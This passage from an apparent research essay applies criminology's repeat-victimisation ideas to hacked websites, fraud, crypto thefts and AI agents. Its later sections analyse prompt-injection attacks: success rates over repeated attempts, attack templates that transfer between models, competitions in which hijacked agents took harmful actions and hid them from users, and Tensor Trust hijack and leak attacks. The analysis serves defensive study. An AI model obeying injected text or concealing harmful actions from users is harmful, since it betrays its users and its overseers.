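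Attackers returned to the same sites more often than chance would predict. The 66,648 attackers averaged 136.8 defacements each, with a standard deviation of 2,764.7. The chance that two defacements picked at random share an attacker is therefore (1 + (2,764.7/136.8)²)/66,648, or 0.6%, about a tenth of the observed figure. Some of the excess may be an artefact, because the researchers' method counts one mass attack on two pages of the same site as a repeat. Some may also come from attackers specialising in one kind of site.

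Even 5.6% may not be low. If the same number of attacks had fallen at random, 2.2% would have been repeats across 200 million websites, or 5.5% across 80 million. When a crime reaches only a small fraction of its possible targets, repeats will be a small share of the total even if past victims are at much higher risk than everyone else. Moneva and colleagues also found that the share rose from 2.3% in 2011 to 11.1% in 2016, at least partly because their records start in 2010 and the early years had few previous victims on record.

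The defacements fit the flag explanation fairly well, because known flaws remain open to any attacker who looks for them. They provide little evidence for or against boosts.

### Phishing pages on hacked websites

Tyler Moore and Richard Clayton studied some of the period that the Zone-H data leave out. They looked at phishing, in which criminals set up a fake page, such as a bank's login screen, to collect passwords. According to *Evil Searching*, a Light Blue Touchpaper blog post summarising the research, 75.8% of the phishing attacks used machines that the attackers had broken into. Attackers broke into about 10% of these machines again within four weeks, and into 20% within six months.

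If the risk had stayed at 10% every four weeks, about half of the machines would have had a second break-in within six months. The totals fit two explanations. The risk to a typical machine may have fallen, perhaps because owners fixed the flaw or attackers lost interest, or the apparent fall may come only from differences between machines, as it did with the shops in the earlier example.

Moore and Clayton counted a second break-in only if it came at least a week after the first. In 83% of these cases the new phishing page was in a different directory, which they thought strongly suggested a different attacker. The one-week minimum was sensible because one attacker may put several pages on a machine after a single break-in. But it excludes the days when the same attacker is most likely to return, so the 83% may overstate how often a different attacker was responsible.

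The best evidence on how strangers found the machines comes from visitor statistics that 2,486 of the sites had left public, which included the search terms that brought people to each site. On 204 machines, Moore and Clayton found searches that only an attacker would be likely to make. Some were for software versions with known security holes, a clear example of a flag. Others were for existing phishing pages, on the theory that a site one criminal had broken into would be open to others. Others were for "shells", control programs that phishers install on a hacked site and sometimes forget to protect with a password.

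A search for phishing pages or shells finds a site only because someone broke into it earlier. These repeat attacks are boosts, but the person who benefits is a stranger to the first attacker. Burglars seem to pass on few tips, and later website attackers don't need any, because the first attacker leaves the evidence, and sometimes the tools, where a search engine can find them.

The timing supports the idea that the searches led to the attacks. For 25 machines, the researchers had daily records from the first break-in to the second. In 20 cases the suspicious search happened on the day of the second break-in, in four it happened earlier and in one later. Machines with such searches were also broken into again more often overall, 20% of them within four weeks and nearly 50% within six months. Moore and Clayton warn that sites with publicly readable statistics may be less secure in other ways.

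They also found that many sites suffered repeated break-ins because nobody had fixed the original flaw. Deleting the phishing page leaves the site as vulnerable as it was before, so a boost effect isn't needed to explain the next break-in.

Moore and Clayton found that hacked websites listed on PhishTank, a public list of phishing pages, were broken into again slightly less often than unlisted ones. They concluded that publishing a site's address did more to get the site fixed than to show attackers where to look. PhishTank did not choose sites at random, so the listed ones may have had more attentive owners to begin with.

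### People who lose money to fraud

Fraud is different because the attacker deals with a person, who may or may not be harder to fool after the first loss. In *Patterns of online repeat victimisation and implications for crime prevention*, Correia studied 10,001 reports of fraud and computer misuse (mainly hacking and malware) that individuals in three Welsh police areas made to Action Fraud, the national reporting centre, in the two years to September 2016. By matching personal details, Correia identified 350 people who had made more than one report. They were about 4% of victims and made 787 reports, 8% of the total.

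That is probably too low. In a national survey, 12% of fraud victims had suffered more than one fraud in a year, and only about 8% of frauds are reported to the police. If each fraud had an independent 8% chance of being reported, then among people who were defrauded twice and reported at least one of the frauds, only 4% would have reported both.

The recording rules distort the count further. If a victim pays the same fraudster several times, the police may record a single crime, which hides the most obvious kind of boost. If someone hacks several of a victim's accounts, the police record a separate crime for each account.

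When people did report again, they usually reported the same type of crime. The table compares how often the next report was of the same type with that type's share of all next reports.

| Type of first report | Number with a next report | Next report was the same type | That type's share of all next reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance-fee fraud | 112 | 59% | 24% |
| Card, banking or investment fraud | 24 | 38% | 6% |
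| Consumer fraud | 179 | 70% | 37% |
| Hacking and malware | 69 | 83% | 18% |
| Other fraud | 53 | 64% | 15% |

Overall, two thirds of victims' next reports were of the same type as the one before, compared with about 26% if the types had been unrelated. The rule about accounts partly explains the hacking figure, but the other types show the same tendency. This tendency could mean that the same fraudster returned, or that some people are lastingly vulnerable to one kind of trick. Repeat victims were also older, with a median age of 57 compared with 50 for other victims, which suggests that flags partly explain repeat victimisation. Correia matched reports by victim, not by offender, so the data cannot show how often the same fraudster was responsible.

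Correia recommends helping victims within two weeks to a month of the first report. The median gap between consecutive reports was 12 days, so half of the repeats would already have happened by then. But in 122 of the 406 gaps, the victim made both reports on the same day, so no warning could have come between them. Without those, the median was 40 days, so help within two weeks could still arrive before most of the remaining repeats.

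Even 40 days may be too short, because the study covered only two years. In the first few months, it could detect only quick repeats. The median gap was zero to seven days in each quarter of the first year, but about 26 to 122 days in each quarter of the second. In July 2015, the collapse of the company that ran Action Fraud's call centre also disrupted reporting. The Welsh data support helping fraud victims promptly, but they are weak evidence for any specific time limit.

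Fraudsters can also pass victims on to one another unusually easily, because a list of people who have paid before, with their phone numbers, is easy to copy and sell. Criminals trade such lists. In a recovery scam, the caller knows that the victim has lost money and offers to get it back for a fee. The second fraud depends on the first, so this is a boost even if the two fraudsters have never met. Farrell and Pease imagine a similar case in which a scammer goes back to people who fell for a phishing email to get their bank details (a repeat) and also looks for others with similar profiles (a near repeat).

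The Welsh figures show little sign of recovery scams, which are a form of advance-fee fraud because they ask for money up front. After a consumer fraud, only 12% of next reports were for advance-fee fraud, half its share of all next reports. After card, banking or investment fraud, where victims tend to have more to recover, the figure was 33%, but that is only eight people out of 24. People who have paid a recovery scammer may also be too embarrassed to report it.

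### Moonwell's four thefts

Moonwell is a lending protocol, a blockchain program that lets people borrow crypto against other crypto they deposit. White lists four thefts from it in *Moonwell loses $8.7 million to fourth exploit in less than a year*: $3.7 million in November 2025, $1.78 million in February 2026, $1 million in March and about $8.7 million in August.

Three of the four thefts depended on the protocol accepting a false or misleading price. The first two involved Moonwell's oracle, the feed that supplies the protocol with token prices. In the August theft, the attacker pushed up the price of a rarely traded token called MAMO, borrowed other assets against it and abandoned the overpriced collateral. The March theft was a governance attack, which abuses the system that lets a protocol's token holders vote on how to run it.

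A broad flag explanation fits the four thefts better than a single unrepaired bug, which should have made them look more alike. Moonwell held a lot of money, and its design gave thieves several ways to reach it. A boost is also possible, since each theft could have drawn attention to the protocol or taught someone how it worked. White does not identify the attackers, so the list doesn't show whether any of them came back.

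Four thefts in ten months may also be partly bad luck. Suppose there were 50 risky protocols, each averaging one theft a year at a constant rate. A given protocol would have a 1.9% chance of four or more thefts in a year, so about one of the 50 would have that many in a typical year, and it would be the one that made headlines. To find out whether a theft raises a protocol's risk, a researcher would need to follow every protocol, including those with no thefts.

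White's list includes another protocol that lost money twice, Term Finance, but the first loss came from a misconfigured oracle. In the second, in August 2026, an attacker bought most of the voting tokens, took control and withdrew $8.5 million. If the first loss was a mistake that no attacker provoked, Term Finance has been the victim of only one crime.

### One flaw in thousands of Coldcard wallets

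The Coldcard thefts of 2026 are a much clearer case of near repeats. A Coldcard is a small device that stores the secret keys to its owner's bitcoin. According to ThaiCERT's *Coldcard Hardware Wallet Vulnerability Linked to Bitcoin Theft* (2026), an error in March 2021 made the device's software create keys with a predictable formula instead of the chip's source of random numbers. Anyone who could work out the possible keys could take the bitcoin without touching the device.

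On 30 July 2026, thieves emptied 1,196 addresses in 41 minutes and took about $70.2 million. Grigera Naón (2026) reported four waves of thefts by 3 August, with losses of nearly $116 million from more than 5,200 addresses. Thieves took about 0.9 bitcoin per address in the first wave and about 0.2 in the later ones, so the first thieves seem to have targeted the richest wallets. Galaxy Research, which traced the transfers, at first identified a handful of coordinated operators. By 4 August it estimated that at least 15 separate attackers were using the flaw independently.

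The victims had nothing in common except the flaw in their devices. That flaw was a flag, and the thefts were virtual repeats, like burglaries of identical petrol stations. But the flaw had existed for more than five years before this wave of thefts, so it cannot explain why so many attackers struck within days of one another, and thieves must have learned something new.

The later attackers may have learned from the first thefts. Bitcoin transfers are public, and within days news reports had identified the affected device. This would be a boost that spread to new offenders and new victims. Alternatively, several groups may have discovered the flaw at about the same time, perhaps from a common source. Galaxy Research found that the attackers acted independently, meaning that they did not appear to be working together, but this does not establish where each of them got the idea. Evidence that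 one of the later groups had started calculating keys before 30 July would count against copying.

Once thieves have emptied an address, they can steal nothing more from it unless the owner adds money. Records of thefts by address would therefore show almost no repeats, even though owners of the same device were in far more danger than usual. A warning based on the first theft would have had to arrive within 41 minutes to help owners in the first wave. Owners whose wallets survived until the later waves had hours or days to move their bitcoin.

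## What changes when the target is an AI agent

The Coldcard thefts hit thousands of people who owned the same device. AI agents often have even more in common with one another than those wallets did, and some of their other features have no counterpart in burglary. Each feature should raise or lower the risk of a further attack, but the evidence on how much comes mainly from laboratory tests and public competitions.

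### What agents share and what strangers can see

Two deployments of one shopping agent run on the same model, often with the same instructions and tools. A weakness in any of these is a flag that every copy carries, so near repeats should be more common among agents than among houses. Agents built on different models can also share tools, so a flaw in a popular tool could affect agents on more than one model. Mao and colleagues describe the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to outside tools and data, as the main interface through which financial agents look up market data and make trades.

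The attack is also easy to copy, unlike most of what a burglar learns. Copying should increase near repeats and make it less likely that the same person commits them. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools for placing injections where agents will read them. Such tools could let people use attacks they couldn't have written themselves.

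Many agents start each session with no knowledge of the last one. A shop assistant who refused a dubious refund would be wary if the same customer returned with a better story, but an agent without memory would have no reason to be. The attacker can therefore keep improving the story, so repeat attacks on the same deployment should become more common. The lack of memory also protects the agent a little, because nothing the attacker planted in one session carries over to the next.

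Strangers can often see that an attack worked. If an agent replies on a social network, other people can read the request and the result, and anyone can look up a wallet's balance on a public blockchain. This should attract new attackers to the same agent and its copies. But thieves can also see when a wallet is empty. Burglars have to guess when their victims will have replaced stolen goods, whereas a thief can have a program watch a wallet and steal from it when the owner refills it. The timing of a second theft may therefore depend more on when the wallet is refilled than on when the first theft happened.

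### The arithmetic of trying again

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an attack that fails once may succeed when the attacker sends the same text again. This gives attackers a reason to retry, so repeat attempts on the same deployment should increase.

If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − 0.95^k. That is 40% for 10 attempts and 64% for 20.

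The independence assumption fails if some deployments resist every attempt. Suppose half of all deployments have a 10% chance of being compromised by each attempt and the other half can't be compromised. The average success rate for a single attempt is still 5%, but the chance of success after many attempts levels off at 50%, because by then nearly all the vulnerable deployments have been compromised.

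| Attempts on one deployment | All deployments have a 5% chance per attempt | Half have a 10% chance, half have none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 33% |
| 20 | 64% | 44% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% |

Tests of real models show the same flattening. In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute repeated each of its agent-hijacking attacks 25 times and found that the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance, practically all of the attacks would have succeeded at least once. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a later test of an Anthropic model by the security company Gray Swan. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, while at least one attack succeeded 33.6% of the time in 10 attempts and 63% of the time in 100. If the attempts were independent, those rates would have been 38% for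 10 attempts and 99% for 100.

For the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, VentureBeat reported an attack success rate of 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th when the model operated a computer through the screen without extra safeguards. Anthropic's later tests of this kind use 14 scenarios, and 11 out of 14 is 78.6%, so all 200 attempts probably failed in three scenarios.

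The system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's 2026 safety report on the model, shows the differences between scenarios much more clearly. Gray Swan's automated attacker made 200 attempts on each of 14 scenarios. About 15 of the 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in the same scenario. If every attempt had had a 0.54% chance of success, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in about nine scenarios.

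In the scenario where the attack worked, the success rate was 7.5%, so the average is far below the risk to a deployment that someone has already breached. This is the same selection effect as with the burgled shops.

Anthropic published results for the later Claude Fable 5.1 on a benchmark of 1,804 attacks that Gray Swan had collected in its competitions. The table shows how often an attacker would succeed at least once.

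| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, was at 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%. Fable 5.1 was weakest when it operated a computer through the screen, at 4.1% after 15 attempts. That test is probably the closest to a purchasing agent using a shop's ordinary pages, which is how agents place most of their orders on Forter's network.

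Few other companies publish such curves. A 2026 comparison by VentureBeat found that OpenAI gave a single score against known attacks, while Google and Meta did not show how success rose with the number of attempts.

The curve can also bend upwards, because an attacker may learn from failures. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) had one language model attack another that was guarding three secrets. The attacker wrote ten attacks per round and revised its approach after each round. Five defences that relied on a model to resist or detect the attacks all failed, after between 39 and 277 rounds. Each time, the attacker made almost no progress for a long period and then obtained the secrets in a single round.

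Hundreds of failed attempts are therefore weak evidence that a deployment is safe. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, argued that someone with a more sophisticated approach might still succeed at a public challenge in which 6,000 attempts had failed. But some defenses do hold up against repeated attempts. Deep and colleagues also tested a simple program that blocked any reply containing text from the agent's confidential instructions, and it stopped all 15,000 attacks. A fixed spending limit enforced outside the model could protect payments in a similar way.

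### Reusing an attack that worked

The best evidence on reuse comes from a competition that Gray Swan ran with government institutes and AI companies. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models by placing text where an agent would read it. An attempt succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and, in most scenarios, hid it from the user. In total, 8,648 attempts succeeded, and success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

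The researchers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks. Many failed the second time, even against the same model, but at least half worked again for the Claude and GPT models. An attacker would need about 200 attempts on average to succeed once against Opus 4.5, but only about two to repeat that success with the same text.

This large boost came only from what the attacker had learned, since the model was just as vulnerable before the first success. Real attackers would usually do worse than the participants, who could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause.

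Attacks that beat one model also worked on others, but unevenly. The 44 that beat Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, had success rates of 44% to 81% on the other models. Those that beat Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 25% to 64% of the time on more vulnerable models. Operators of almost all agents therefore have reason to worry when a well-defended agent is breached, but a breach of a weak one mainly concerns those running other weak agents. However, the Opus 4.5 result rests on only 44 attacks, and participants may have inflated the transfer rates by adapting successful attacks from one model to another.

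One participant wrote an attack template, and 63 slightly different versions of it succeeded. Together, these versions worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. An attack can therefore work, with small changes, on agents that do quite different jobs, as well as on copies of the same agent.

Old attacks may often fail against new models. Gray Swan chose the 1,804 attacks in its later benchmark because they transferred well between models, yet a single attempt on Fable 5.1 succeeded only 0.1% of the time. Anthropic notes that models attacked in the competitions usually do worse on the resulting benchmark, because participants tailored attacks to them. Knowing how to attack one model is therefore most useful against that same model.

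All of these tests used staged tasks. Gray Swan has started a bug bounty on production agents, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), so results from agents in real use may follow.

### Updates that remove and add weaknesses

A model update can protect thousands of deployments at once, which should reduce both repeats and near repeats. In Anthropic's test of agents using a web browser without safeguards, attacks succeeded 31.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 3.7% of the time against Opus 5. Cheaper models, which companies may use in large numbers, are improving too. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes one example, Claude Haiku 5.5.

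Other updates add weaknesses. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that Mythos 5 and its safeguards were less effective at blocking prompt injection than before. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did roughly as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test, but was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

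An old weakness can also remain after an upgrade. Anthropic's classifiers send some requests for Fable 5.1 to the older Opus 4.8, mostly because the requests look related to hacking. In one test on coding tasks, 57% of attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded, all through an older model. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a breach.

That test used an improved version of Gray Swan's automated attacker, trained for longer and on more varied attacks. It succeeded in 91% of attempts against Opus 5, compared with 2.7% for the earlier version on the same tasks. Anthropic considers this attacker much better placed than a real one, because it trained on the same scenarios used in the test. Even so, a better attacker can sharply raise an agent's risk without any change to the agent itself.

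A model update changes the baseline b(i) in the repeat-risk formula for many targets on the same day. A bad update could therefore cause a burst of breaches that looks like a boost, even if each attacker acted independently. To tell the two apart, researchers need to know which model version answered each request, including any fallback.

### One breach among 500 copies

Suppose there are 500 identical deployments, and a breach of one gives each of the other 499 a 0.1% chance of a follow-on breach. The follow-on rate n is 499 × 0.001, or about 0.5. The average total, including the first breach, is 1/(1 − n), or about two.

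Trying the successful text on one other copy is enough to produce a 0.1% chance. If the attacker picks that copy at random from the other 499 and the text works half the time, each copy's risk is 1/499 × 0.5, or about 0.1%. If the attacker and any imitators try it on three copies, n is 1.5, which is enough for breaches to keep multiplying.

The length of a series also varies widely around the average. If the number of breaches that follow directly from each breach has a Poisson distribution with a mean of 0.5, 61% of initial breaches lead to no others, but about 8% start a series of five or more. A company that has had several breaches that led to no others may still be at risk of a long series.

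It is less clear how n depends on the number of copies. If each copy's risk stayed at 0.1%, n would reach 2 with about 2,000 copies. The risk could plausibly stay constant if the attacker runs a script against every copy. But an attacker who types each attack by hand has time for only a few targets, so n would hardly change as the number of copies grew.

### Five predictions

If the findings on burglary carry over to AI agents, records of breaches should show five patterns.

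Repeat attacks should come soon after the first. If an operator suffers exactly two breaches in a year and the risk is constant, the chance that they fall within 24 hours of each other is about 0.5%. The prediction is wrong if the real gaps between breaches are no shorter than a constant risk would produce. To test this, researchers would have to count all the losses from one hidden text as a single attack.

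The second attack should use the same method as the first. Ideally, the two texts would belong to the same attack family, meaning they are edited versions of one another. As with burglary, the prediction is wrong if quick repeats don't resemble the first attack more closely than slow repeats do.

Breaches should spread more among companies that share software than among companies in the same industry. After a breach at a travel agency, the risk should rise more for a florist whose AI agent uses the same model and tools than for another travel agency with different software. Because companies in one industry often buy the same products, a test has to compare pairs of deployments that share only software with pairs that share only an industry. The prediction is wrong if breaches cluster in time at least as strongly among the pairs that share only an industry.

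A few attackers will probably commit most of the repeat attacks, as they did with website defacement. This prediction is wrong if repeats are spread among attackers about as evenly as expected by chance. Because text is easy to copy, researchers should count the people who write attacks separately from those who use them. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, each of the four most widely applicable attack families came from a single participant, which suggests that a few writers could matter a lot even if many people use their attacks.

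Finally, breaches should fall sharply after a repair that removes the weakness the attacker used. Attackers may lose interest anyway, so repaired deployments have to be compared with similar breached deployments that nobody repaired. If breaches fall just as much in both groups, the repair made no difference. A sharp fall would not distinguish a flag from a boost, because removing the weakness should stop both strangers and returning attackers.

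### The case against the analogy

Unlike burglars, who choose a house, many people who place prompt injections may never choose a victim. *SoK: PIAtlas* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found more than 12,000 injections, or about one per 100,000 addresses. It also cites a Google study in which malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. As with mass website defacement, most victims of untargeted injections would be new, and any repeat victims would mainly be those whose agents are weak or read many pages.

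This is a serious objection to the prediction that attackers will return quickly, at least for purchasing agents. It applies less to customer service agents, because someone who messages a company's agent has chosen that company. Indiscriminate attacks should still spread among agents that share software, since the same text would work on any agent with the same weakness.

Quick central fixes could also prevent repeat targeting. A model provider can retrain a model or add a filter for all its customers, whereas nobody can repair the back door of every house in a city at once. If the fix arrives before anyone reuses the attack, n is close to zero. But the first wave of Coldcard thefts took 41 minutes, and a program could try the same text on hundreds of agents in less time. The provider also doesn't control a shop's refund rules or a wallet's spending limit, so the operator would have to fix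 any weakness there.

After emptying an agent's wallet, attackers may move on to another operator's copy of the same agent that still has money. Repeats against the same operator would then be rare and near repeats common, and a breach would matter more as a warning to other operators than as a sign of further danger to the first. A shop's refund agent is different because the shop keeps supplying money, so a trick that worked once may work again.

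## Attack records from a game of AI-guarded bank accounts

Tensor Trust is an online game in which language models guard players' accounts and players rob one another. Its record includes failed attempts as well as thefts, with the attacker, target, time and exact text of each. This record is much fuller than those for burglary and website defacement. Police rarely hear about houses that a burglar tried and gave up on, and the Zone-H archive is missing most second defacements within a year. The main study of the Tensor Trust record follows the victims rather than the attackers, but it also contains some evidence on attackers who came back.

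### How the game works

Toyer, Watkins and colleagues released the game in 2023 and describe it in *Tensor Trust* (2024). Each player has a virtual bank balance and defends it with an opening instruction, a secret access code and a closing instruction. A player might tell the model to reply "access granted" to the word "marmalade" and "access denied" to anything else. An attacker picks another account and types text, which the game places between the two instructions before sending everything to the model. The attacker sees the model's reply but not the defence.

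An attack succeeds only if the model's entire reply is "access granted". Some attacks, called hijacks, make the model output this directly. Others make it output the access code, which the attacker then types in.

According to *What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), a successful attacker takes 10% of the victim's balance, or 5% if the defence has no closing instruction, and the game then locks the account for up to an hour. A failed attack earns the defender a small reward. Because each theft takes so little, the account remains worth robbing, with 48% of its money left after seven thefts of 10%. In this respect it is more like a shop's refund agent than a crypto wallet that a thief can empty at once.

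Players can open a history of every attack on their account, which shows the attacker's name, the full text, the model's reply and any money lost. The designers expected players to use this history to repair their defences and to copy attacks that worked. Everyone else sees only a public feed of recent heists, with account names and amounts but no attack texts.

In an earlier version of *Tensor Trust*, Toyer, Watkins and colleagues (2023) noticed players at the top of the leaderboard reusing attacks on lower-ranked accounts with weak defences, which they called "farming". They first banned attacks on accounts more than one rank below the attacker's, then allowed them with a handicap, such as a ban on vowels. They don't report whether the top players robbed the same accounts repeatedly or moved from one weak account to the next. The record probably understates how much farming there would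 have been without these rules.

### Why nearly every theft was a repeat

Chen and colleagues analysed all 563,349 attack records from 17 June 2023 to 17 February 2024. Of these, 415,644 were attacks on other players. In the rest, players tested their own defences or experimented in a practice area. The attacks on others came from 3,244 players and targeted 4,415 accounts, and 7.9% of the attacks succeeded.

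That is about 32,800 thefts. There were only 4,415 accounts, so at least 86% of the thefts were from an account that someone had already robbed.

Chance alone would produce about the same high share of repeat thefts. If 32,800 thefts fell at random on 4,415 accounts, nearly every account would be robbed several times. As with website defacement, the share of repeats depends mostly on the number of possible targets. The timing of the thefts and the identity of the thieves are more informative.

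### Attackers who succeeded within the hour

The game counted an attack as a failure if the model's reply began with "access granted" but continued with other words. Chen and colleagues report that after 58% of these 9,621 near-misses, the same attacker hijacked the same account within an hour.

Only 22 of the 5,573 successful hijacks used the same text as the near-miss. One reason is that the game set its models to choose the most likely words, so the same text usually got the same reply. An attacker usually had to change something, and the model's reply gave a clue about what to change.

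The 58% needs a comparison with ordinary failures before it can show that a near-miss sharply raised the risk to an account. An attacker who made 10 or 11 independent attempts, each with the average 7.9% chance of success, would succeed at least once about 58% of the time without learning anything. Near-misses may mainly identify attackers who were already in the middle of a long series of attempts.

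The other figure concerns leaks, in which the model revealed the access code without granting access. In 68% of the 7,164 leaks, the attacker entered the code and took the money within an hour. A leak is already a breach, because the model has revealed a secret it was supposed to keep. The theft then depends on what the attacker learned from that breach, so it is a boost, as when a burglar returns with a stolen key.

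This pattern is also partly a product of the game's rules, under which revealing the code and using it are two separate attacks. A researcher who counted them as two crimes would find a very strong boost effect, even if no attacker robbed the same account twice. But the figures do show that defenders had little time, since most near-misses and leaks were useful warnings only if someone acted on them within an hour.

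### What happened after owners changed their defences

To study repairs, Chen and colleagues counted the first time each attack family hijacked each account. They automatically grouped texts into families by how many short character strings the texts shared. A research assistant who did not know the study's questions checked 130 pairs of texts within families and judged that all the pairs were edited copies and 98% used the same technique.

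There were 12,531 such breaches, on 3,316 accounts. Nearly three quarters of them therefore hit an account that a different family had already beaten.

Most breached accounts kept the same defence because nobody was looking after them. The owner returned within a week of the breach in only 27% of cases. When owners did return, they had changed the defence by the end of the week in 78% of cases, and within an hour in 32%.

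Owners changed their defence within a day after 17% of all breaches. Many of these changes would probably have happened anyway, because active players often adjusted their defences. When Chen and colleagues compared breaches with failed attacks on the same account, a change within a day was only 3.3 percentage points more likely after a breach.

Attacks from the same family succeeded much less often after an account changed its defences, whatever prompted the change. The table compares these accounts with others that the same families attacked during the same periods.

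| Attacks included | Breached account, before the change | Breached account, after | Other accounts, before | Other accounts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All later attacks from the same family | 52% | 22% | 25% | 26% |
| Only breaches with attacks both before and after the change | 54% | 24% | 30% | 28% |

Where nobody changed the defence, later attacks from the same family succeeded 55% of the time. The rate for repaired accounts was 52% before their repair, so the two groups seem to have been about equally weak at first. After the repair, the breached accounts were about as resistant to the family as the rest of the accounts in the game. Testing the prediction that breaches fall after a repair requires this kind of comparison, and the results support the prediction.

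Of the 2,688 breaches that led to a changed defence within a week, 46% were followed by at least one more attack from the same attack family after the change. These 1,243 pairs of account and attack family had 9,907 further attacks, or about eight each, not necessarily by the original thief.

### The difference-in-differences estimate

Successful attacks might fall after a repair for unrelated reasons. For example, the attack family could have become less effective against all accounts because players had started to use it carelessly. A difference-in-differences estimate adjusts for this by subtracting the change for other accounts from the change for the repaired account.

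In the second row of the table, success fell by 30 percentage points against the breached accounts and by 2 points against the others, which gives a rough estimate of 28 points for the difference. Chen and colleagues estimated it at 24.5 points. They calculated the difference separately for each breach and gave more weight to breaches with more precise results.

This estimate rests on only 203 breaches, about 8% of those followed by a repair within a week. A breach could contribute only if the same attack family was used against both the victim and other accounts, before and after the change. The 203 breaches involved 123 accounts and 62 attack families. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 13.3 to 36.2 points. Five families account for 45% of the weight, but leaving out any one of them still gives an estimate between 22.1 and 29.5 points.

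Owners also typically took longer to change the defence after these 203 breaches, at 16.8 hours compared with 2.9 hours for all repaired breaches. An account repaired within minutes is seldom attacked again before the repair, so there is usually nothing to compare. The estimate therefore mainly describes slow repairs against popular attacks.

The effect is larger when texts have to be more similar to count as a family. It is 16.5 points with a looser definition of a family, 37.8 points with a stricter one and 47.4 points for the exact text that caused the breach. Different breaches contribute to each estimate, but the pattern suggests that the repairs worked better against the original text than against edited versions.

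These figures exclude attacks from other families. Since most breaches hit accounts that an attack from another family had already breached, a player could fix one weakness and soon be robbed through another. The overall theft rate for repaired accounts may therefore have fallen by much less than 24.5 points.

### How victims spread attacks

Victims also copied the attacks that had worked on them. Active players both send and receive more attacks, so Chen and colleagues needed a comparison to measure how often this happened. For each text a player received, they selected up to five texts that other players had sent to other accounts in the previous 24 hours. Those accounts used the same model and had similar balances. The player had never used the comparison texts and did not receive them within the next 14 days.

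The table shows how often players used each kind of text against someone else within a week.

| Result when the player received the text | Number | Used against another player within a week |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | 13,839 | 10.0% |
| Leaked the access code | 7,164 | 7.4% |
| Near-miss | 9,621 | 1.0% |
| Failed | 215,205 | 0.72% |
| Never received (comparison texts) | 1,220,305 | 0.03% |

Copying was fast. Among the successful attacks that players reused within two weeks, 81% of the reuse came within a day.

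When the same text succeeded against one player and failed against another, the player it succeeded against was more likely to reuse it. The gap was 7.3 percentage points after allowing for differences between defences and between the attackers who sent the text. This suggests that players did not copy successful texts simply because those texts were better.

Players might also have learned the attacks by chatting with the people who sent them. If so, they should have picked up those attackers' other texts too, but they used those texts no more often than the comparison texts. This makes the explanation less likely, although an attacker could have shared only one trick.

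Players paid attention to whether an attack had made money rather than whether the reply looked like a success. The research assistant judged that 98% of near-miss replies at least partly granted access, yet players reused near-misses about as rarely as failures. When the same attacker followed a near-miss with a successful hijack, the victim reused the successful text in 18% of cases and the near-miss text in 1.4%.

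Of the 18,817 successful hijacks in this part of the analysis, 23.2% used a text that the attacker had received before first using it. Such texts made up only 8.9% of attempts, but 16.4% of those attempts worked. When attackers tried a text that nobody had submitted before, the success rate was only 4.1%. In another 14.8% of successful hijacks, the attacker had received edited versions of the text. The longest chain of copying ran through seven victims in succession.

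In the repeat-risk formula, the share of crimes that are follow-ons equals the follow-on rate n. If none of the hijacks that used received texts would have happened without the earlier attack, exact copying by victims would contribute 0.23 to n. The real contribution is probably lower, because some players would have found the same text elsewhere or succeeded with a different one. Edited copies would add to the contribution from copying.

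Receiving an attack rarely turned a player into an attacker. In 61% of cases, the recipient attacked no one in the following week. An attack's success raised reuse of its text by only 0.4 percentage points among players who had made no attacks in the previous week, but by 17.4 points among those who had made at least 50. Of the 3,244 players who attacked others, only six used a received text in their first attack.

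Among real agents, honest operators who fall victim to an attack may almost never use it on others. A florist whose refund agent has lost money is unlikely to rob another florist. The people most likely to reuse a published attack are those already carrying out attacks, so a public warning that describes an attack could help them. The game suggests that they would copy it quickly, and mainly if they could see that it had worked.

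### How far the game resembles real thefts

The stakes were tiny. In a launch post also titled *Tensor Trust*, Watkins, Wang, Svegliato and colleagues joked that the players' motive was "the need to acquire imaginary internet points". The rules allowed and rewarded attacks, so players didn't risk arrest or a blocked card. Real attackers may give up sooner or avoid a victim who has noticed them, but they can also earn real money by going back.

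Players also took revenge, which few real victims can do. In a third of the cases where a player reused an attack, the targets included the person who had sent it. Excluding pairs in which each player had attacked the other at least five times reduced one estimate of a successful attack's effect on reuse from 8.8 to 5.4 percentage points.

The game's rules also affected who attacked whom. Attackers usually chose from a list of about ten accounts with balances similar to their own. A short list makes it likely that an attacker will meet the same account again by chance. But a theft makes the thief richer and the victim poorer, so it may remove the victim from the thief's next list. The lockout prevented anyone from robbing an account again right after a theft, when a returning burglar would be most likely to strike.

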